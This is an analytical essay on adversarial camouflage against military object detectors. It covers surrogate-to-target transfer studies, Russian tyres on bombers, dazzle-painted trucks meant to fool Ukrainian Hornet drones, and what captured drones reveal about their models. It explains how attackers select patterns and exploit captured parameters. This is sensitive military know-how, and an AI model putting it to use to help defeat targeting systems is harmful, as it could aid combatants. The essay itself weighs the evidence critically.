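Some recent studies measure transfer on objects that armies care about. The US Army's research laboratory funded *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), and some of its researchers worked on the study. The team used an image generator to repaint cars in aerial photographs of New Zealand so that they matched their surroundings and fooled a known detector, then ran other detectors on the pictures. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*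 tested a clothing pattern on computer-rendered people, after developing it on a single detector from the widely used YOLO family. Liu, Wang and colleagues used four detectors of different designs to develop a paint pattern for a whole car, then applied it to a 1:18 scale model and photographed the model.

| Study | Test | Average result | Detector that resisted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Aerial photographs, digital | Precision falls from 97% to 27% | Falls to 39% |
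| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | Rendered people, digital | Precision falls by 0.37 | Falls by 0.18 |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Photographs of a scale model | Fools 71% to 73% of the time | Group averages only |

The three studies use different measures, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. But in the first two, the attacker's result on the most resistant detector is clearly worse than its average. In the Voronoi tests, the average fall was 0.37, but the falls ranged from 0.18 to 0.51, even though all the detectors belong to the YOLO family and were trained on the same public images. An army that planned on the average fall could get only about half of it.

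Fang and colleagues' results suggest that not all of the effect is transfer. Faster R-CNN's precision fell to 22.9% when they computed the paint on Faster R-CNN itself, and to 11.4% when they computed it on another detector, ViTDet. If the paint worked by exploiting flaws peculiar to each detector, paint computed on ViTDet would be unlikely to work better against Faster R-CNN than paint computed on Faster R-CNN. At least part of the effect probably comes from painting cars to look like grass, trees or roofs, which would make them hard for any detector to find. Fang and colleagues also repaint the car for every photograph. They tried a physical version by projecting the paint onto 3D-printed models and photographing them with a phone, but they tested it on the detector they had designed the paint for.

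That leaves Liu, Wang and colleagues' scale model as the best physical evidence that paint can fool unseen detectors. Their paint lowered unseen detectors' confidence in the car below 50% in 72.8% of photographs for convolutional detectors and 70.6% for transformers. Both figures were about ten points higher in their driving simulator. They also found that patterns developed on one surrogate kept some effect on similar detectors but failed on dissimilar ones. Using two surrogates helped little if the two were alike.

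There are several reasons to expect a lower success rate on a real road. In their simulator the virtual camera was 5 to 40 metres from the car and never more than 50 degrees above the horizon. The reported success rate also includes whatever an arbitrary bright paint scheme would have achieved. And their choice of surrogates may have made the test easier. They compared the gradients of a pool of detectors, took four that differed strongly from each other as surrogates, and used the rest as targets. This tends to leave targets that resemble at least one surrogate, since a detector unlike all the others would probably have become a surrogate itself. The truck crew can't be sure that the drone's detector resembles any of their surrogates.

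*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes a similar design, in which paint was developed on one detector and tested on several unseen ones. The physical tests used 1:24 scale model cars. Tests of transfer on full-size vehicles filmed from the air would be much more informative.

Shrestha and colleagues' decals, by contrast, disrupted object detectors little more than an ordinary decal of the same size. But their decals covered only part of the vehicle, whereas Liu, Wang and colleagues painted the whole car and photographed it from lower angles, which is closer to what an attack drone sees. Shrestha and colleagues' comparison with an ordinary decal is the fairer test, but none of these studies combines such a comparison with full paint and low angles.

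### Choosing without feedback

An attacker usually tries different methods, colours and starting points, and ends up with dozens of candidate patterns. Without queries, it can't test them on the target to find the best one, so it has to choose by surrogate scores alone. Korgialas and colleagues' results show how badly this can go. The table gives the share of lower-quality fakes that fooled at least one of the three surrogates, and the share that fooled one of the unseen targets.

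| Method | Fooled a surrogate | Fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 99.9% | 3.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 6.8% |
| TI-FGSM | 91.4% | 15.1% |
| AutoAttack-PGD | 100% | 19.6% |
| ARMOR++ | 100% | 44.3% |

TI-FGSM fooled the target twice as often as MI-FGSM and four times as often as DI-FGSM, but an attacker would probably discard it because it has the lowest surrogate score in the table. The other methods have nearly identical surrogate scores, but their success rates on the target differ by a factor of more than ten. Once every method fools the surrogates nearly all the time, an attacker can't use surrogate scores to choose between them.

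The attacker can get better information by developing its patterns on some of its models and then testing them on another that played no part in the design. An invented example shows what this can and can't do. An army develops patterns P and Q on surrogates A and B and keeps model C in reserve. The numbers are success rates.

| | Pattern P | Pattern Q |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates A and B, average | 97% | 84% |
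| Reserve model C | 35% | 60% |
| Target, if it resembles C | 30% | 55% |
| Target, if it doesn't | 45% | 20% |

P is the better pattern on the surrogates. If the target resembles C, choosing P is wrong and loses the army 25 points. Testing on the reserve model would have revealed this and given a realistic idea of the success rate. But if the target doesn't resemble C, relying on the reserve model would lead the army to choose Q, which is then wrong by the same margin. Holding a model back doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker still has to judge which of its models is most like the enemy's.

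If the two kinds of target are equally likely, both patterns have an expected success rate of 37.5%, but the worst case is 30% for P and 20% for Q. The army could also paint half of its trucks with each pattern. It would then get 42.5% against the first kind of target and 32.5% against the second. The average would still be 37.5%, but the worst case would be better than with either pattern alone.

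Picking the candidate with the best score adds another error, because that score is likely to be partly luck. Suppose that a hundred candidates each fool a surrogate in exactly half of all possible views, and the attacker tests each on 100 photographs. The scores will vary by chance around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best will typically be about 62%. An attacker who picks that candidate will overestimate its success rate by 12 points, even if transfer is perfect. Testing it again on new photographs would correct this error, but not one caused by a mismatch between surrogate and target.

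Physical conditions can also change the ranking, as they did for the roof patches and ground strips in the previous section. Suya and colleagues call for better criteria for choosing the most promising candidate. Until such criteria exist, a high surrogate score is mainly evidence that the attack works on the attacker's own models.

### When the military model is different

A sceptic could still object that a military model differs from anything the attacker has. The objection is strongest for the sensor. A thermal camera records heat, so colour patterns hardly register, and surrogates that work on colour pictures are useless however well their perturbations transfer to other colour detectors. The attacker would need thermal surrogates and a material that changes how warm the truck appears. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* mentions clothing made with aerogel, an insulating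 material, that fools thermal detectors even when the wearer moves. Ordinary cameras also differ from one another. Woo and Lee cite Wei and colleagues' finding that the image processing inside different cameras strongly affects whether a physical patch keeps working.

A pattern painted on a truck is vulnerable to changes in colour. In the study that introduced the Voronoi patterns, changing the colours but keeping the shapes removed most of the effect. Dust, fading and different camera colour settings cause milder changes of the same kind.

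The evidence on training data is thin. RAND's test varied the data, but only on a toy problem. Awad and colleagues, Serrano and colleagues, and Korgialas and colleagues all trained the surrogate and target on the same pictures, an advantage an army may not have.

Still, some of that advantage may be real. Korgialas and colleagues warn that all five of their detectors started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which may have made the surrogates and targets more alike. They regard this as a flaw in the experiment. But CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers also rely on open-source vision models. If a drone's software started from public parameters that the attacker can download, the shared starting point is realistic. None of these studies shows how much of the resemblance remains after engineers retrain the model on battlefield pictures.

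Preprocessing is a problem mainly for delicate perturbations. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compressed perturbed pictures as JPEG files. Depending on the attack, only 1% to 19% kept practically all of their effect. The attacker could query the target, so these figures don't measure transfer, but they are evidence that routine processing can easily remove fine noise. The two attacks with the coarsest patterns survived best. Paint on a truck has to be coarse, so compression should harm it less.

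Changes of scale may matter more. Hartnett and colleagues' patches stopped working when the picture shrank by about a tenth. Korgialas and colleagues found a smaller effect. When the target resized each picture at random and averaged its answers, ARMOR++'s success rate fell from 44.3% to 27.6%. They had not adapted the attack to this defence, and an attacker who expects resizing can design for it.

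The objection rules out unsuitable surrogates and makes success less likely even with a suitable one, though nobody has measured how much less likely on a military model. An attacker who recovers the enemy's software could avoid most of this guesswork, at least until the enemy updates it.

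## The view that crude changes of appearance need no model

An attacker uses a surrogate to find a particular pattern that the model misreads. If almost any drastic change confuses the model, the attacker can skip that search. It only has to guess what the training pictures look like, which isn't hard for its own trucks and aircraft, and make the real object look different from those pictures. Russia appears to have tried this at least twice, by laying tyres on its bombers from 2023 and by painting bold patterns on its trucks in 2026.

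### Tyres on bombers

A satellite photograph from 28 August 2023 shows tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 480 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked the base many times. Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft, including an Su-34 combat jet.

Some observers thought the tyres were a makeshift shield against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) instead favours the explanation that Russia wanted to confuse the seekers of incoming missiles (the sensors that find the target in the last stage of flight). Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles and had begun firing a version of its own Neptune missile at targets on land. All three reportedly use infrared imaging, and seekers of this kind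 compare their images with a stored library of targets. A bomber covered in tyres might not match its entry in the library. A stored library isn't a trained neural network, so "out of distribution" doesn't strictly apply, but the attacker's reasoning is the same. The two explanations are compatible, since a tyre could spoil a match and stop some fragments.

The best-known comment on the tyres comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. In CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), the transcript of a public panel, she describes a model used to detect a plane from above. Once there are tyres on the wings, she says, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

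The War Zone reported this as American confirmation of why Russia had used the tyres, but the transcript supports a narrower claim. Moore was describing a problem in her own command, where users who notice that the enemy has changed its appearance can't quickly get a model retrained. If retraining takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. She did not name Russia in that passage, although the moderator had just mentioned Russian tactics. Nor did she discuss anyone's motives, give test results or describe a missile that missed.

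Given her job, Moore had probably seen or heard of tests, and she called the tyres the "classic unclassified example". Her remark is therefore decent evidence that tyres confuse some models, but it is poor evidence of what Russia intended and no evidence that tyres ever saved a bomber.

Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, presumably to draw missiles away from the real ones. This is harder than putting tyres on a real aircraft, because the software has to mistake the painting for an aircraft, not just fail to recognise one. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be convincing enough. Ukraine's defence ministry says its drone software tells real equipment from decoys by geometry, surface texture and thermal signature, Euromaidan Press reports. If the software uses the same cues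 to recognise trucks, stripes would change the texture but not the geometry or most of the thermal signature.

### Stripes on trucks

Pictures of the painted trucks began to circulate at the end of May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one of broad, fairly straight zebra stripes and the other of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both extend over the wheels and tyres. According to a Russian blogger, the paint is meant to throw off the Hornet, a polystyrene drone that reportedly costs $6,000.

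Most reports compare the trucks with dazzle camouflage, which the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, explains in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that the shapes made it harder for submarine crews to estimate a ship's speed and heading from cues such as the height of its masts and the angle of its bow. A drone doesn't need such estimates to label a truck. Khomenko reports in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* that the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express raised this objection within days. So whatever effect dazzle paint had on ships is a poor guide to its effect on trucks.

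Humphreys told RFE/RL that dazzle paint pushes vehicles out of distribution, because they no longer look like the images the classifier learned from. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told the outlet that an algorithm learns on its own which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with which label. Forest green paint and the letter Z would be obvious cues for a Russian military truck. If the training set contains no dazzle patterns, De Cubber expects the detector to perform worse.

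De Cubber also gave a reason why a military model might be especially easy to confuse. Its developers limit how freely it generalises so that a model trained to find military buses doesn't also flag school buses. This protects civilians, but it also makes the model more likely to miss a military truck with unusual paint.

### Unfamiliar doesn't mean invisible

The argument has a gap, because unreliable output can still be right. The paint hides the truck only if it pushes the detector's score below the threshold for reporting a vehicle, and Humphreys's argument does not guarantee that. Humphreys himself is cautious, saying in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) only that an AI that encounters a striped truck "may not realize" what it is looking at.

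RAND's Jeep is a useful counterexample. None of the detectors had a "Jeep" category, yet they usually found the Jeep when it had no patch on it. One detector often labeled it a building, which would be good enough for the attacker if the drone only strikes trucks. But a Jeep looks much like other cars, and a striped truck may differ more from what a detector was trained on than a new model of car does.

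The random patches that researchers used as controls are the closest thing to a laboratory test of crude changes, because they were made without using a model. In digital tests by Du and colleagues, the average effect of a random pattern would lower a car's detection score from 0.9 to about 0.64 in the street, which still counts as a detection, and to 0.44 in the car park, just below the threshold. RAND's large random patch clearly weakened one detector and had no effect on another.

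So an arbitrary pattern can substantially impair detection, but the amount depends on the scene and the detector. Full truck paint covers far more surface than a roof patch and might do more. However, the same studies found that computed patterns usually did better than random ones in digital tests. An attacker who skips the computation accepts a weaker effect in return for not depending on a surrogate, and still needs either a model or outcome feedback to find out whether the stripes work well enough.

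### How long a pattern lasts

Humphreys expects any one paint job to work only briefly. Ukraine would need to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. Russia could then change the pattern and start again. RFE/RL noted that this cycle may already have begun, since the swirling design appeared soon after the zebra stripes.

Every striped truck that a drone films adds to Ukraine's collection of images, so the more trucks Russia paints, the sooner Ukraine can train its models to recognize the paint. Developers may not have to wait for footage. Newdick points out that they can train algorithms quickly in a digital environment, where they could presumably render trucks in any number of patterns. He adds that it's unclear how hard it would be to keep up with an unlimited supply of new patterns.

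At the panel with Moore, the moderator, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague's view that models have to change every week because Russian tactics do. Suppose Russia repaints its trucks every 30 days. If Ukraine needs a week to adapt, each pattern works for at most 7 days out of 30. If it needs Moore's six months, each pattern works until Russia replaces it. Crude paint can therefore give lasting protection or only a few days of it, depending on how quickly the model's owner adapts.

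Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, warns that if a model's owner trains it too aggressively on one pattern, it may start flagging things that look similar, such as the logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building.

### Reasons the paint could backfire

Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert and development director at a Ukrainian defence company, told the broadcaster 24 Канал in *Помогают украинским дронам* (2026) ("They Help Ukrainian Drones") that black and white stripes stand out very clearly against summer greenery. Newdick concludes that such paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. That condition is hard to meet if, as Brave1 says, a human authorises every strike. It is easier to meet if one operator oversees several drones at once, as the Hornet may allow, because the operator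 then has little time to look at anything the software hasn't flagged.

Marijan thinks the paint would offer very little protection if the drone mainly uses a thermal camera. Defense Express says thermal sensors would be unaffected, but this may be slightly too strong, since black paint warms up more than white paint in the sun and the stripes could show faintly. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says the outcome depends on how the drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or is used with thermal camouflage. The objection about heat may apply less to the tyres on the bombers, because a layer of rubber changes the shape and warmth of the surface as well as its colour.

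Ukraine could also use the stripes to find Russian trucks, since a striped truck is almost certainly Russian and an ordinary green one can belong to either army. Newdick notes that nothing else on the battlefield looks like the stripes, so a drone that has learned the pattern could treat anything painted with it as hostile. Khrapchynskyi thinks adding the camouflage to the database would be enough, and that the pattern would then help guide the drones.

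These objections affect whether the paint is worth using at all, and a simple calculation shows how. Let s be a truck's monthly risk of destruction from strikes that begin when software flags it, and h its risk from strikes that begin when a person notices it. If the paint lowers the first risk by a fraction a and raises the second by a fraction b, the total becomes

(1 − a)s + (1 + b)h,

and the paint helps only if as is greater than bh. The figures below are invented. They assume a total risk of 10% without paint, and that both a and b are 40%.

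| Share of the risk that begins with software | Risk with paint | Risk with paint once drones hunt the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.6% | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 12.4% | 14% |

In the last column, the paint raises the software risk by 40% instead of lowering it. The same coat of paint can therefore reduce truck losses, have no effect or increase them, and its effect can reverse after a software update that the crew never hears about. Russia can't easily estimate any of the numbers involved. A defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military intelligence, that most Ukrainian Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting. But these may include strikes in which a person chose the truck and the software only steered the drone.

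Some Russian units have tried the opposite disguise. *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones* (Khomenko) describes a military Ural truck in occupied Crimea repainted as a civilian dump truck. The partisan movement Atesh reported on 15 June that the practice was growing in Crimea and around Henichesk (Litnarovych, 2026, *Russian Forces Disguise Military Vehicles as Civilian Trucks Near Crimea Supply Routes*). This disguise also needs no model. It makes the truck look like something the software has learned not to target, and it may deceive the operator as well. Ukraine can't respond by targeting dump trucks without endangering real ones, so the disguise shifts part of the risk onto civilian drivers.

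### What is known about the results

Very little evidence is public, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the zebra paint on Russian vehicles would not stop his units. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos", he said, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and the first pictures were only a few days old. His claim also covers strikes by pilots who pick out trucks by eye, so it could be true even if the paint defeats the software completely.

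Russian doubts carry more weight because they go against the speaker's interest. One of the bloggers who publicised the paint thought it unlikely to have any effect on modern AI algorithms, and added that only combat experience would show whether it worked.

Brave1 gave the most careful answer. Its spokesperson told RFE/RL that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but had "no comment on the specifics". Brave1 would have had reason to refuse whether or not the paint worked, because any honest answer would give Russia the feedback it lacks. Learning that the paint worked would encourage Russia to paint all its trucks, while learning that it failed would prompt Russia to try something else.

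Reports from July 2026 onwards haven't settled the matter. Humphreys's laboratory restated the argument about training data in July, and added that models are often brittle because they rely on very specific features. It published no measurements. Other reports describe the Ukrainian campaign as a whole:

- RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, cites 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, as assessed by analysts. Almost all of that month came before the first pictures of striped trucks.
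- ACLED's *Ukraine’s drone campaign is dismantling Russia’s military supply network* (2026), from a group that monitors armed conflict, judged at the end of July that the campaign had succeeded, partly by responding to Russian adaptations.
- The source who spoke to Janes in September said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, though against targets inside Russia, whereas the striped trucks appeared in occupied Ukraine.

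The paint evidently didn't stop the campaign. It may still have saved some trucks or exposed others, but we can't tell from these totals because they don't separate painted trucks from plain ones. Even separate counts would be hard to interpret, since crews may paint the trucks that face the most danger.

### Acting without knowing

The tyres and the stripes show that an army will change the look of valuable equipment without knowing whether the change fools anything, though not that such changes work. Their use contradicts one inference from RAND's scepticism, that an enemy who can't measure an attack won't try it.

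The reason is probably cost. Marijan calls the paint a relatively quick, low-cost tool, and says it suits a war of attrition, in which each side accumulates small advantages and forces the other to spend resources on adapting. The stripes could therefore be worthwhile even if they never protect a truck, as long as Ukrainian engineers spend more time on retraining than Russian crews spend on painting. Moore worried about the same thing from the model owner's side when she spoke of spending "inordinate amounts of time" on computer vision for little gain. But the stripes may also make trucks easier to find, and an attacker who counts only the price of paint ignores that risk.

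It's also uncertain how much the painters knew about the Hornet drone. *American Hornet* (2026), by the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, draws on Russian analyses of Hornet debris, so Russian specialists had examined at least some wreckage. Militarnyi dates the drone's arrival in Ukraine to spring 2025, while RFE/RL dates it to spring 2026. If the earlier date is right, Russia may have had a year to study the wrecks before the first striped truck appeared, and the crude paint may be partly based on what its specialists found.

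## Whether captured weapons give the attacker a model to test

How much Russian specialists could learn from Hornet debris depends on what survived the crash. They could identify the drone's computer from a scorched circuit board, but little else. If they recovered an intact drone with readable storage, they might obtain the model itself and could then test any paint against it as often as they liked. Specialists in this war routinely test captured systems. Radio Svoboda's *Що бачить російський дрон* ("What a Russian Drone Sees") describes a hidden Ukrainian workshop where specialists analyse the design, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones almost nonstop.

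Most of the public evidence comes from Russian weapons that Ukraine recovered. In those cases Russia owns the model and Ukraine is the attacker, even though Russian drones are hitting Ukraine.

### What a wreck can yield

| What investigators recover | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| Computer and camera | The type of sensor and a rough limit on the size of the model |
| Stored imagery | The drone's route, and what it expects to see on the way |
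| List of target classes | Which objects the drone hunts |
| Recognition software | The type of network, and so a better surrogate |
| Model parameters | White-box attacks and unlimited offline queries |
| A working drone | Tests of the whole system, including camera, tracking and steering |

The camera is often the most useful piece of hardware, because an attacker who finds a thermal camera can ignore colour patterns. The computer limits the size of the model, since a small board can only run a small network fast enough to steer the drone. An attacker can usually buy the same board. Ukrainian investigators keep finding Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but it is available on resale markets, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. If a drone has no antenna, no operator is watching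 its video, so a pattern only has to fool the software.

The stored images that investigators have reported finding show terrain, and the drone compares them with its camera view to stay on course. They are easy to mistake for the images used to train its target recognition, which can stay with the developers. The terrain images could still show the attacker which way the drone was going to approach, and the viewing angle matters a great deal to anyone painting a vehicle to fool the drone.

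An army that has the list of target classes knows what to protect first. It could also disguise its equipment as objects that aren't on the list, as Russian units may hope to do when they repaint military trucks as civilian ones. But an object that isn't on the list isn't necessarily safe, as RAND's Jeep example shows.

Captured recognition software improves the attacker's surrogate, though it's unclear by how much. In RAND's small digital test, an attacker who learned the architecture lowered the target's accuracy by only three more points than one who didn't. The deepfake studies suggest that the general type of network can matter much more.

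An attacker that has the target's parameters no longer needs its attacks to transfer from surrogate models. Its success rate rises by roughly the gap between its success on its own surrogates and its success on the target. RAND's gap was ten points. Korgialas and colleagues' attack fooled the surrogates every time and one unseen target 44% of the time, so having that target's parameters might have raised the success rate by more than 50 points. Captured parameters therefore help most when attacks transfer poorly.

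The attacker can also query its copy without limit. At 30 pictures a second, the 1,000 queries that Liu and colleagues allowed per image would take 33 seconds. Designing a paint pattern for a truck takes more queries, but testing a thousand versions on a thousand photographs each would still take about nine hours on one computer.

A working captured drone also gives the attacker the rest of the system around the model. The attacker could find out, for example, whether the real tracker is as capable as the one RAND assumed.

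A captured model doesn't remove the physical limits that made RAND's patches fail on the Jeep. But RAND's team could find out that the patches had failed by running the detectors on its footage, which the truck crew can't do. A captured model would make this kind of test possible even for an army that never computes a perturbation. Russia could photograph a striped truck and a plain one from a drone, run both sets of pictures through a Hornet's software, and see whether the stripes change the results.

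### The drones over Zaporizhzhia

The most detailed public case comes from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, where Ukraine says Russia started testing autonomous drones in May 2026. The drones were Molniyas, cheap aircraft made of foam and plywood. In the CSIS study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) traces the design to volunteers working in garages before the state paid for mass production. An ordinary Molniya has no target classifier to attack. An operator locks it onto a target, and simple machine vision then steers it towards a moving object that contrasts with its background.

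Some of the drones over Zaporizhzhia had unusual equipment. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a recovered Molniya with no antenna, only a camera and a computer. He said the only other drone found with this equipment was the V2U, a Russian model that reportedly flies in groups and picks its own targets. According to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*, no independent laboratory had yet publicly confirmed which chip the Molniya carried.

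On 6 July one such drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officials said that the drone's Nvidia chip was not encrypted. They could see its terrain images and examined code that showed which types of target the drone had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that the drone had then chosen its exact target, most likely the tanks.

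Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, describes the other evidence that no human was steering. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Wrecks from Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas.

How well this evidence holds up varies:

- **The hardware** has outside confirmation. Some drones had failed to explode, and officials showed reporters the debris of two of them. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they contained a Jetson Orin.
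- **The code and images** rest on the word of Ukrainian officials, who have not published them. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.
- **The choice of the propane tanks** on 6 July is an inference from the code, the missing antennas and the flight path. It fits what air defence officials say about other strikes, in which Russia aimed at pumps and tanks at petrol stations and at military recruitment centres.

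If the officials describe the code correctly, it is better proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI than the Nvidia module, which Bondar told The New York Times "is the best proof." Students and start-ups also buy the module, and the module alone isn't enough to tell what software it ran.

The central question for an attacker is whether the Ukrainians also obtained the model's parameters, and nobody has said publicly that they did. But a drone without an antenna can't send its video to a distant server, so the trained network has to be on board. If investigators could read the terrain images and the code, they could probably copy the network too. Ukraine would then only need to get the software to run correctly on new pictures to query the model without limit, but no official has described doing that.

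Even the list of targets could help. A city that knows drones are looking for propane tanks can move the tanks, cover them or build something around them. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told The New York Times that the drone had learned to track specific objects in virtual reality. If that is right, Ukrainian engineers could render similar scenes and train a fairly close surrogate model without the parameters.

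### What other wrecks revealed

Other recovered weapons gave investigators less, at least in public. The table separates what they found from what they or others concluded.

| Weapon | Recovered | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Small piloted drone, 2024 | Intact drone with an Orange Pi 5 computer | How well its guidance software works |
| V2U, June 2025 | Jetson Orin, camera, 128-gigabyte drive, laser rangefinder, modem | Navigation by terrain pictures; choice of its own targets |
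| Shahed of the MS series, June 2025 | Jetson Orin, infrared camera, radio modem | Recognition of preset targets |
| V2U, October and November 2025 | The same type of drone without any modem | Fully autonomous operation |
| S-71M cruise missile, August 2026 | Jetson Orin | Any use of AI at all |

The small drone of 2024 shows the luck involved. It fell in the Kherson region after Ukrainian jamming. Its operator had forgotten to arm the board that should have blown it up on impact, and its machine vision system, which could also trigger the charge, had not yet locked onto a target, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*. The commander who presented the drone described the hardware and how it would help inexperienced pilots, but not the contents of its software.

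Ukraine's military intelligence service published its examination of the V2U drone on 9 June 2025. It stated that the drone can search for and select targets, but said only that it "likely" navigates by comparing camera images with stored terrain photographs (as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*). Euromaidan Press identifies the board that holds the Nvidia module as a Leetop A203, while Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) identifies it as an A603.

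Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) judged that it was not clear what the V2U had learned to attack, which was the more useful question. An attack in May 2025 shows why the list of classes matters. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at a group of vehicles and at people near a market. According to Long War Journal, the software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have told it to treat civilian vehicles as targets, since troops often use them. Making a civilian car look more clearly civilian might help its driver in the first case but would achieve nothing in the second. Watching the attack can't settle which explanation is right, but examining the software could help.

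More was public by April 2026. Bondar mentions recovered V2U software, from which analysts inferred that Russia was developing further versions, including one for deliveries. The drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, an object detector that anyone can download. Knowing this would help an attacker build surrogate models, but it doesn't replace having the trained parameters. Bondar's description is also a little odd, because it says the network recognises vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", whereas a YOLO detector normally assigns every detected object to a class. Bondar may be describing two pieces of software as one, or Russia may have changed the network.

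*Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that the Shahed's Jetson Orin provides target recognition, but does not say that anyone read a model from it. Ukrainian intelligence was more careful about the S-71M, saying only that its module "may indicate" the use of AI (Levytska, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the missile's module was made in March 2025, which matters for export controls but does not help anyone fool the missile.

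Export controls help explain why the public record contains many chips but few models. Levytska reports that Ukrainian intelligence publishes components to help partners block their supply to Russia. Publishing a model's contents would not serve that purpose, and it would warn Russia to change the model. The published findings therefore probably understate what Ukraine has recovered.

### A claim to have run the enemy's model

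On 6 December 2026 Russian state media reported a case close to the one in the bottom row of the first table. Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at the Russian drone developer Centre for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, said that engineers had broken into the "brain" of a Ukrainian Hornet drone. He said they put its computer into a "cybernetic sleep" and made it fly simulated missions, in which it found and destroyed targets, until they fully understood how it worked. Vesti.ru's *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (2026) ("Russian Engineers Hacked the Brain of Ukraine's Hornet Drone") adds that they gained access to protocols and data libraries.

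If this is true, Russia has the target model and can query it. Simulated missions are a sensible way to do that, because a drone designed to fly for an hour before it searches for trucks may do nothing on a laboratory bench.

But the only evidence is a statement by Kuzyakin, a designer with an interest in impressing the public. He gave no date for the work, no test results and no example of a target the Hornet misses. In late October, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) ("Myth of 'Smart AI' in Ukraine's Hornet Drone Dispelled"), he had said that the Hornet has no "smart AI" and uses preset algorithms for navigation and recognition. The two statements can both be true, since a trained detector with fixed parameters is in a sense a preset algorithm, but they leave it unclear what kind of model his engineers claim to have run.

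The publicity also didn't mention camouflage. Yuri Knutov, a Russian military commentator, said the hack would make it possible to copy American technology (Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026), "Copying of US Technology Discussed in Russia"). Building a copy of the Hornet requires much the same access as fooling one, so a successful break-in doesn't reveal which the attacker intends.

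The striped trucks appeared about six months before this announcement. If the engineers had finished their work before the trucks appeared, Russia could have tested the stripes on the Hornet's software before painting the trucks. Otherwise, a test may have come later and may explain any future change in the paint.

### Radar parts and a fighter plane

Armies tested captured equipment long before it contained neural networks. In February 1942 British paratroopers raided a German radar station at Bruneval, on the coast of occupied France. A radar technician with them dismantled a Würzburg radar, and they brought the main parts back to Britain along with a captured operator. British scientists examined the parts and learned how the radar worked and over what range of frequencies the Germans could tune it, which they needed to know to jam it. In July 1943 British bombers began dropping Window,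 strips of metallised paper that filled radar screens with false echoes. The British had worked out the principle of Window separately, so the raid deserves only part of the credit. They had held it back for more than a year, largely because they feared that Germany would copy it.

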